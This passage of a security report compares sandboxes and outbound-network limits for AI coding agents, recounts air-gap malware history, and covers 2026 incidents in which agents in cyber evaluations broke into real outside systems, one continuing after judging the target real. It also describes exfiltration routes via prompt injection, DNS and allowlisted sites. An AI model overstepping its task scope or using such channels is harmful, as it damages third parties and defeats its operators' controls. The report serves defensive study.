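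| Network access for commands | Open, subject to permission rules; with the sandbox on, no destination until someone allows it | Off |
| Files that commands can change | Any the user can, subject to permission rules; with the sandbox on, the project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |

Codex is safer by default because it blocks network access even for new users who don't know the block exists. But a user who turns on network access gets unrestricted connections unless they also enable a separate proxy, which is off by default. Once enabled, the proxy allows no outside destination until the user lists one.

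Claude Code's sandbox starts with an equally empty list, but commands can still run outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. CrewAI had to remove the same kind of fallback. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after a person or a classifier approves. A rule that already allows the command also approves the retry, so the user may see no prompt. Settings can turn off both behaviors.

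The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent has a similar gap. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* states that the firewall does not apply to MCP servers or setup steps, and that users should not consider it a comprehensive security solution.

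Claude Code and Codex both restrict loopback connections more than a typical firewall does. On Linux, a sandboxed Claude Code command has a private loopback address and can't connect directly to other services on the host. On macOS, the sandbox blocks such connections unless the user allows them. Codex's proxy blocks connections to loopback and private network addresses by default. A sandboxed command would therefore have trouble reaching a local service such as AutoGen Studio, although the user's own browser could still reach it.

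OpenAI relaxes that last default for its own staff. In May, OpenAI (2026) described an internal policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its sample settings also let Codex contact local services, which helps with testing software but exposes any local service that lacks a login. Another sample rule lets Codex view GitHub pull requests outside the sandbox without approval. The command is read-only, but a stranger may have written the text it returns if the project is public.

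### Why NVIDIA pairs network limits with write limits

Of NVIDIA's three mandatory controls, one limits connections and the other two limit file writes. They stop different things:

| What the attacker wants to do | Network limit | Write limits |
|---|---|---|
| Send private keys to an outside server | Stops it | No effect |
| Control the machine remotely | Stops it | No effect |
| Plant code in a file that runs when the user next opens a terminal | No effect | Stop it |
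| Add a startup command to the MCP settings | No effect | Stop it |
| Delete the project's own files | No effect | No effect |
| Get the agent to show a password in its reply | No effect | No effect |

The write limits also help stop code from getting around the network limit. Code planted in a startup file runs later, outside the sandbox, with the user's normal connections, so a sandbox that blocked only the network would just delay theft until the user next opened a terminal. For the same reason, Anthropic's sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's settings and to startup files in the project folder, even if the user has made that folder writable.

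NVIDIA is stricter than either product about approvals. It wants a fresh approval for every action that breaks the isolation rules, because an attacker could later exploit a remembered approval. Claude Code can remember an approved site for the session or permanently, and OpenAI lets its staff approve a type of action for a whole session. NVIDIA acknowledges that people who see many prompts stop reading them, so it proposes a narrow allowlist for routine needs to keep prompts rare.

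The three controls don't stop a hostile MCP startup command that is already in a project when the user opens it. Partly for this reason, NVIDIA also recommends sandboxing the whole application. It advises running the agent in a virtual machine, keeping passwords out of the agent's environment, and regularly replacing the sandbox so that old code and credentials don't accumulate.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* covers six months of assessments in which the company's testers attacked agents, mostly ones that people use through a chat interface. Where outbound network access was strictly limited, the testers couldn't open a direct connection to the agent's machine and had to work through the agent. This was slower and less reliable because the agent might start refusing requests, forcing them to restart the session.

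Even so, the testers could often get credentials by persuading the agent to show them in the chat. An outbound rule can't stop this, because the chat is how the agent is supposed to communicate. This method works for someone who can talk to the agent, such as an insider, but an attacker who only plants text in a file wouldn't normally see the reply.

NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often the attacks succeeded, so the assessments can't show how much protection the limits gave. NVIDIA ranks network limits third among its recommendations, after controlling who can use the agent and running its commands in a sandbox. One of the sandboxes it recommends is its own product, OpenShell.

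Official guidance doesn't treat network isolation as sufficient either. The NSA recommends combining a filtering proxy with sandboxes and minimal privileges. David C's test is to consider the worst an attacker could do with an agent's tools, which may still include deleting files when the agent is offline.

### Name lookups left open

A DNS lookup can pass through several servers before it reaches the one responsible for the domain. An attacker who controls that domain can read the query and choose the response. Lookups can therefore carry small amounts of data in both directions, even when a firewall blocks every ordinary connection.

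Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes it to an overly broad list of commands that ran without confirmation. An attacker who could get text into the agent's context could make it read a file and send out the contents. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, by the researcher who found the flaw, explains that the data was sent out through DNS. He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4 by 6 June. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of August 2025.

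This was a failure of the approval system, since Claude Code's network sandbox did not become generally available until October 2025. The present sandbox handles DNS lookups more safely because commands can't contact a DNS server directly, and the proxy looks up a name only after the name has passed the allowlist.

The other case involved AgentCore Code Interpreter, a product from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that runs code for AI agents in virtual machines on AWS's servers. AWS had described the product's Sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access", according to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) by the security company BeyondTrust. BeyondTrust found that DNS lookups still worked and used them to control the interpreter remotely and copy out test data.

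The attacker first had to get code running in the interpreter, for example through prompt injection. The amount of data at risk then depended on what the interpreter's role could access. BeyondTrust found that AWS's starter kit created a default role that could read all of an account's stored passwords and all its files in S3, Amazon's storage service.

The repair took more than seven months:

- **1 September 2025:** BeyondTrust reported the flaw, and AWS reproduced it three days later.
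- **1 November:** AWS released a fix, but withdrew it within weeks.
- **23 December:** AWS decided not to fix the flaw and to change its documentation instead.
- **16 March 2026:** BeyondTrust published its findings.
- **15 April:** AWS closed the route in Sandbox mode.

AWS said publicly that the service was "operating as expected" and needed lookups to reach S3. This explains why lookups were on, but not why AWS had documented the mode as having no external access. AWS now describes it as having limited external access.

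AWS had advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, which runs in a private network they configure themselves. On 26 April, the blogger behind haitmg.pl tested the modes and found that Sandbox mode was tighter, but that VPC mode still leaked through DNS unless the customer had added a DNS firewall. Customers who had followed AWS's advice without adding one could by then have been less protected than those who had stayed in Sandbox mode. The result comes from one person's tests, but it is consistent with AWS's statement that customers are responsible for controlling lookups in VPC mode.

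### Permitted sites that can carry data out

An allowlist controls which sites an agent can contact, but many useful sites host pages or files that anyone can create. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (June 2026) described a flaw in Claude Code's web-fetching tool. Anthropic had pre-approved the whole domain of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Planted text could direct the agent to files in an attacker's area of the site. Hugging Face counts downloads, and the attacker could use those counts as a covert channel.

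An organization that restricted only the command sandbox would have missed this, because the web-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox. Blocking uploads, a common precaution, would not have closed the Hugging Face channel, which needed only downloads. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users of Codex's cloud version can restrict the types of web request as well as the domains, for example to prevent uploads.

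Codex's cloud version offers a ready-made allowlist of sites that software projects often need. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* argues that this list still gives data several ways out, and that attacks demonstrated by researchers still work. PromptArmor sells security for AI products, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. But its general point is hard to dispute, and Anthropic also warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can let data out. A narrower list is safer, and an internal copy of the packages a project needs is safer still, because the agent then doesn't have to contact a public site.

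### Flaws in the sandbox itself

A correct rule gives no protection if the software misreads it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two such flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox.

In one (CVE-2025-66479), a sandbox setting meant to block all outbound traffic instead allowed connections to any address. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025. According to Aonan Guan, who found the other flaw, Anthropic assigned the CVE to the underlying software library and did not warn Claude Code users. An organization could have used the setting for more than a month without learning of the flaw.

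In Guan's case, the proxy and the operating system read a specially written site name differently, so the proxy approved it as a permitted site but the computer connected to the attacker's. The attacker still needed a way to run code in the sandbox, such as prompt injection. Guan says the flaw had been present since the sandbox's release in October 2025.

Anthropic replied that its own team had found the flaw first, published the corrected code on 27 March 2026 and included it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. This answers the suggestion that Anthropic needed him to find the flaw, but not his complaint that there was no CVE and nothing in the release notes. As with OpenCode's quiet fix, users had no notice that they might need to check for earlier leaks.

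Anthropic now publishes a short test that confirms commands run inside the sandbox. An operator should also try to contact a site that the rules forbid. This second test would have exposed the reversed setting immediately, but not the flaw Guan found, which appeared only with an unusual site name.

A downloaded project can also weaken the sandbox that is supposed to contain it. Claude Code reads some of its sandbox settings from files in the project, and those settings can name commands that run outside the sandbox. If an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory, versions since 2.1.285 ignore project settings that loosen it.

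### How much independent testing there is

Researchers have published little on outbound restrictions for agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers by main subject and found only one on outbound network control, which mostly concerns messages between agents. None of the isolation papers retested its design against the methods other researchers had used to defeat deployed rules.

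One study that Rashidi reviews collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found ways past 69% to 99% of them, depending on the method of attack. These lists are weaker than a network block because they try to name every dangerous command, but the result is still a good reason to test a restriction against an attacker who knows how it works.

The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 included coding agents for the first time, and contestants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of the product. They demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although the vendors already knew about several of the flaws in Claude Code and Codex. The contest shows that skilled attackers can break current products, but not whether strict limits on outbound network traffic would have reduced the harm.

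### What isolation costs

Installing packages is the most common difficulty. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex's cloud version handles it in two phases. A setup script downloads the project's packages with internet access, and the agent then works offline by default. OpenAI also removes any passwords the user has configured before the agent starts. This protects them from malicious text that the agent reads later, but not from a poisoned package that runs code during installation, when the connection and the passwords are both available. If the agent needs another package halfway through a task, it has to work without that package unless someone changes the environment.

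Looking up documentation is easier to replace. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages maintained by OpenAI instead of contacting live sites. The results may be out of date, and OpenAI advises treating them as untrusted because an indexed page can still contain text planted by an attacker. An air-gapped agent can't use the index, so it depends on documentation that someone has imported.

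Some tools don't work in a sandbox even when their destination is on the allowlist. In Claude Code, most database programs ignore the proxy and fail to connect, and Docker is incompatible with the sandbox. The usual fix is to run the tool outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that if such a tool acts on a file in the project, Claude can edit that file and then run the tool. Each exception can give Claude a way to run code on the host, and people are more likely to add exceptions when a strict sandbox is inconvenient.

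Air-gapped sites also receive updates later. MITRE records that Claude Code users with automatic updates received the fix for the 2025 DNS flaw, and that Anthropic later forced remaining users off versions older than 1.0.24. An air-gapped site that imports software quarterly could have kept the flawed version for three months. The delay would have mattered little for that flaw, because stealing data through DNS needs a connection to the outside, but it would matter much more for a flaw like the one in Semantic Kernel's hotel search, which lets an attacker's code run without any connection.

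## What happened to isolated systems in practice

Governments and industrial operators used air-gapped networks long before AI agents existed, and attackers have repeatedly run malicious code inside them. In many documented cases, staff or contractors unknowingly brought the code in during ordinary work.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, or self-copying program, that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and became public in 2010. The security company Symantec explains in its February 2011 dossier that Stuxnet targeted programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Engineers often program these controllers from Windows computers that have no network connection. Stuxnet changed the controllers' code, probably to sabotage the equipment, and hid the changes.

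Symantec suggests that the worm got in when the attackers infected the computer of a contractor or an insider, perhaps through a removable drive, but it calls this account "only speculation". The worm then spread over the internal network, and a removable drive carried it to a computer that was never online.

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that every infection began outside the Natanz plant, contrary to earlier stories that the worm had escaped from there. According to Dark Reading, the five were companies in the supply chain for Iranian industrial control systems. In *More on Stuxnet*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes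 an analysis arguing that contractors sooner or later carried infected devices and USB sticks into the plant, so the attackers never had to break through its defenses.

Dark Reading adds that researchers questioned whether USB sticks caused the first infections at those companies. Symantec's data are mixed. At one company, someone plugged the same infected drive into three computers. At another, the infection came only 12 hours after the attackers built that version of the worm. That left little time to deliver a drive by hand, although Symantec warns that some computers' clocks may have been wrong.

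Stuxnet could take commands from a server on the internet, but its developers apparently expected the most important computers to be offline. They built everything the sabotage required into the worm, and copies on the same internal network could update one another. Stuxnet also inserted itself into project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, and ran when someone opened an infected project. A software project with a hostile MCP startup setting could work in much the same way on a developer's offline machine.

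On 22 August 2010, Symantec stopped seeing new Stuxnet infections in Iran. Its monitoring could detect only computers that contacted the worm's command server, and Symantec thought Iran had most likely blocked those connections, rather than that the worm had stopped spreading. Blocking outbound connections can therefore hide an infection from outside observers without ending it.

### Seventeen sets of malware, all using USB drives

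The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all publicly known malware frameworks (sets of tools) designed for air-gapped networks. It counted 17, including four that came to light in the first half of 2020. ESET knows three of the 17 only from leaked documents and has never found a copy of them.

ESET found that all 17 malware frameworks it reviewed used USB drives to move data across the air gap. One passage of the review says "practically all", but the main findings and the section on how the malware got in state this without exceptions.

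More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or autorun files, which tell Windows to start a program when someone inserts a drive. Some shortcut files exploited flaws in Windows to run code without any user action. Other frameworks required a user to open a disguised document or installer, or someone with physical access to start the malware deliberately.

About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so their developers had to decide in advance what the malware would do, usually find certain files and copy them to a drive. The others could also receive commands on a drive, but most understood only a few. This supports the view that an air gap makes it much harder for an attacker to explore a network and adapt to it.

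All 17 frameworks were for spying, and at least one was also for sabotage. Spying dominates partly because ESET counted only malware with an offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker. A program carried in on a drive that deleted files without reporting back would not count. The review is therefore good evidence about theft across an air gap, but little evidence of how often imported code causes damage without stealing anything.

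Researchers have also shown that data can cross an air gap by physical means that need no drive or cable. ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used such means, and advises defenders to deal with known attack methods first. For most isolated sites, this means starting with the procedure for bringing in files.

### GoldenJackal: a USB drive as a slow connection

In 2024, ESET described two further toolsets from GoldenJackal, an espionage group. The group used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and the other against a government organization in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET reconstructed the embassy attack as follows:

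1. Malware on an internet-connected computer copied itself to any USB drive that someone inserted.
2. Someone plugged the drive into an isolated computer and opened what looked like a folder, which started the malware there.
3. The malware saved information about the isolated computer to the drive.
4. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware sent this information to the attackers and put the programs they sent back on the drive.
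5. The next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated computer, the malware ran those programs without any further action by the user.

ESET inferred the first two steps of this system partly from a similar tool the group used later, and it never found the component that must have copied stolen files onto the drive. It also doesn't know how the attackers infected the first computer. Kaspersky, another security company, has reported that GoldenJackal used malicious documents and software with hidden malware to do this.

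Because a drive moved back and forth between the isolated network and outside computers, the air gap delayed the attackers' commands but did not stop them. An attacker has to include every step in the original material only if nothing comes back out. A site can stop this exchange by never returning a used drive to an outside computer. That would have stopped GoldenJackal from sending programs chosen for a particular machine, but not Stuxnet, which carried everything it needed on the way in.

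### Newer cases and weaker neighbors

Attackers still use removable drives. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and linked to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. The attack began with Windows shortcut files, as many older attacks did. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that the group used six tools, including some that infect removable drives to reach air-gapped systems.

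Other attackers have reached isolated networks through related organizations with weaker protection. The security company Trend Micro observed the group Tropic Trooper move from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. The group apparently expected the military to check USB drives more carefully than the hospital did.

ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes attackers who stayed inside organizations' networks for up to ten years, including critical infrastructure networks with no direct connection to the internet. They first broke into internet-facing systems and used those to reach the isolated networks. According to Assured (2026), the security company Sygnia discovered the breach and attributed it to Velvet Ant, an espionage group linked to China. The attackers tampered with the login system to keep their access.

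The Highland networks could be reached through other machines, so they were not air-gapped. The case is more relevant to a host that has no internet connection of its own than to an air-gapped one. An agent platform on such a host has the same weakness if staff use it from laptops that are also online, because an attacker who controls a laptop can send requests to the platform.

### What an isolated agent has to import

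None of these attacks involved an AI agent. They are still relevant because an isolated agent depends on regular imports, and each kind of import gives an attacker a possible way in.

| Import | Why the site needs it | What could go wrong | Parallel in the older cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages and updates | To build software and fix known flaws | Installing them may run an attacker's code | Installers with hidden malware |
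| Project files | To give the agent code to work on | A setting or script may start a program | Stuxnet in Step 7 projects |
| Documents | To give the agent something to read or search | Planted text may steer the agent | Disguised documents on USB drives |
| Models | To replace an older model | The model may behave badly in ways that tests missed | None |

The agent needs updates and new material to work on, so a site can't avoid these risks by refusing all imports. The operator can only limit what comes in and check it.

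The checks also work better for some imports than for others. A digital signature can show that a package or model came from its publisher, but not whether someone tampered with it before the publisher signed it. A malware scanner may recognize a hostile program but may miss planted text, which can look like an ordinary paragraph. A model file consists mostly of numbers that nobody can check by reading, so the site has to rely on the publisher and on its own tests.

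### Where the comparison fails

An isolated agent is in some ways in less danger than this history suggests, because few companies with an offline coding agent would be worth the effort such attacks can take. ESET concluded that advanced groups were behind all 17 frameworks, and these groups chose their targets carefully. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting managers and testers. Stuxnet's attackers also needed the target's design documents, a copy of its equipment for testing and two compromised digital certificates.

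Many of the older attacks also relied on drives that staff moved freely between computers. A site that brings everything in through one checkpoint, and blocks USB drives elsewhere, gives an attacker fewer chances. This protection lasts only as long as people use the checkpoint, and they have a reason to avoid it if a package they need today will take a month to arrive.

An agent is an easier target in other ways. Stuxnet exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, while text planted for an agent to read may not need any software flaw. GoldenJackal had to get a person to open a fake folder, but an agent routinely opens unfamiliar files.

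An agent can also do some of the exploring that an air gap otherwise makes difficult. People who wrote one-way malware had to specify which files to look for. The instruction in the Java testing tool jqwik to delete its tests and code didn't say where those files were, because an agent that obeyed could find them. An attacker therefore needs to know less about an isolated machine if an agent there will interpret the instructions.

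Malware can also reach a site that the attacker did not choose. Stuxnet had a specific target but spread to computers in at least 1,800 network domains, most of them presumably of no interest to its creators. A poisoned package could similarly enter an isolated network through a routine import, even if its author had never heard of the organization.

### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

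In July and August 2026, three organizations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests:

- OpenAI (2026) had intended a highly isolated environment in which the network served only to install packages, but the isolation failed, and its models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models were supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake had left access open, and in six test runs the models broke into the real systems of three organizations.
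- AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, states that the institute had isolated the agents from its own systems but deliberately given them internet access, and that in 10 of 122 runs they took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, with no resulting harm found.

In all of these cases, the agents were trying to complete the tasks their testers had set, and no outside attacker planted text or sent a command. Isolation therefore has to contain an agent's own actions as well as keep attackers out. Checking imported files does not stop an agent from going beyond its task.

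However, the tests were unusual because each task asked the agent to break into something, and the testers had removed or reduced the safeguards that normally block such activity. AISI also found that errors in some of its prompts made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted scope, though some agents went outside that scope even when they had what they needed. An office assistant that summarizes documents has much less reason to try to get out of its isolated system.

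The AISI case also provides little evidence about how well isolation works, because the agents had permission to use the internet and did not try to escape from the sandbox that protected AISI's other systems. It does show how much an agent may do with an open connection that its operators provided only for downloading tools.

In Anthropic's tests, the prompt falsely told the models that they had no internet access, so they mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. One model recognized that a target was real and stopped, while another continued after concluding that it was probably attacking a real company. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell models not to use the internet, rather than that they have no access to it, and to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

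People may also have been less watchful because they believed the environment was isolated. Anthropic's incidents began in April, but it found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to review old tests. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. At AISI, where everyone knew the connection was open, general security monitoring raised an alarm three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

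Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a monitor that can block an action before it runs, and has moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. OpenAI does not report a similar mistake in its setup, so checking the settings might not have prevented its incident. Operators also have to look for flaws in the software that enforces the isolation, as researchers did with the commercial sandboxes that leaked data through name lookups.

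### Which cases become public

Case reports can't show how often isolation fails. A security company has good reason to publish a breach it discovers, but an operator whose network has stayed clean has nothing to announce. Nobody knows how many air-gapped networks there are, so ESET's 17 frameworks can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Many failures also stay hidden. ESET learns about new malware largely from reports sent by its customers' computers, and isolated computers can't send them. SecurityWeek notes that a sample of USBStealer, one of the 17 frameworks, dates from 2005, although researchers first described it publicly in 2014. The record therefore omits some breaches and most successes, and it isn't clear which omission is larger.

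Anthropic's reviews are unusual because they include tests in which nothing went wrong. The six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic examined, or about one in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure how often isolation fails, because Anthropic does not say how many of those runs had a working internet connection. In a separate check of its recent internal tests, Anthropic found that no model had broken out of its sandbox. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.
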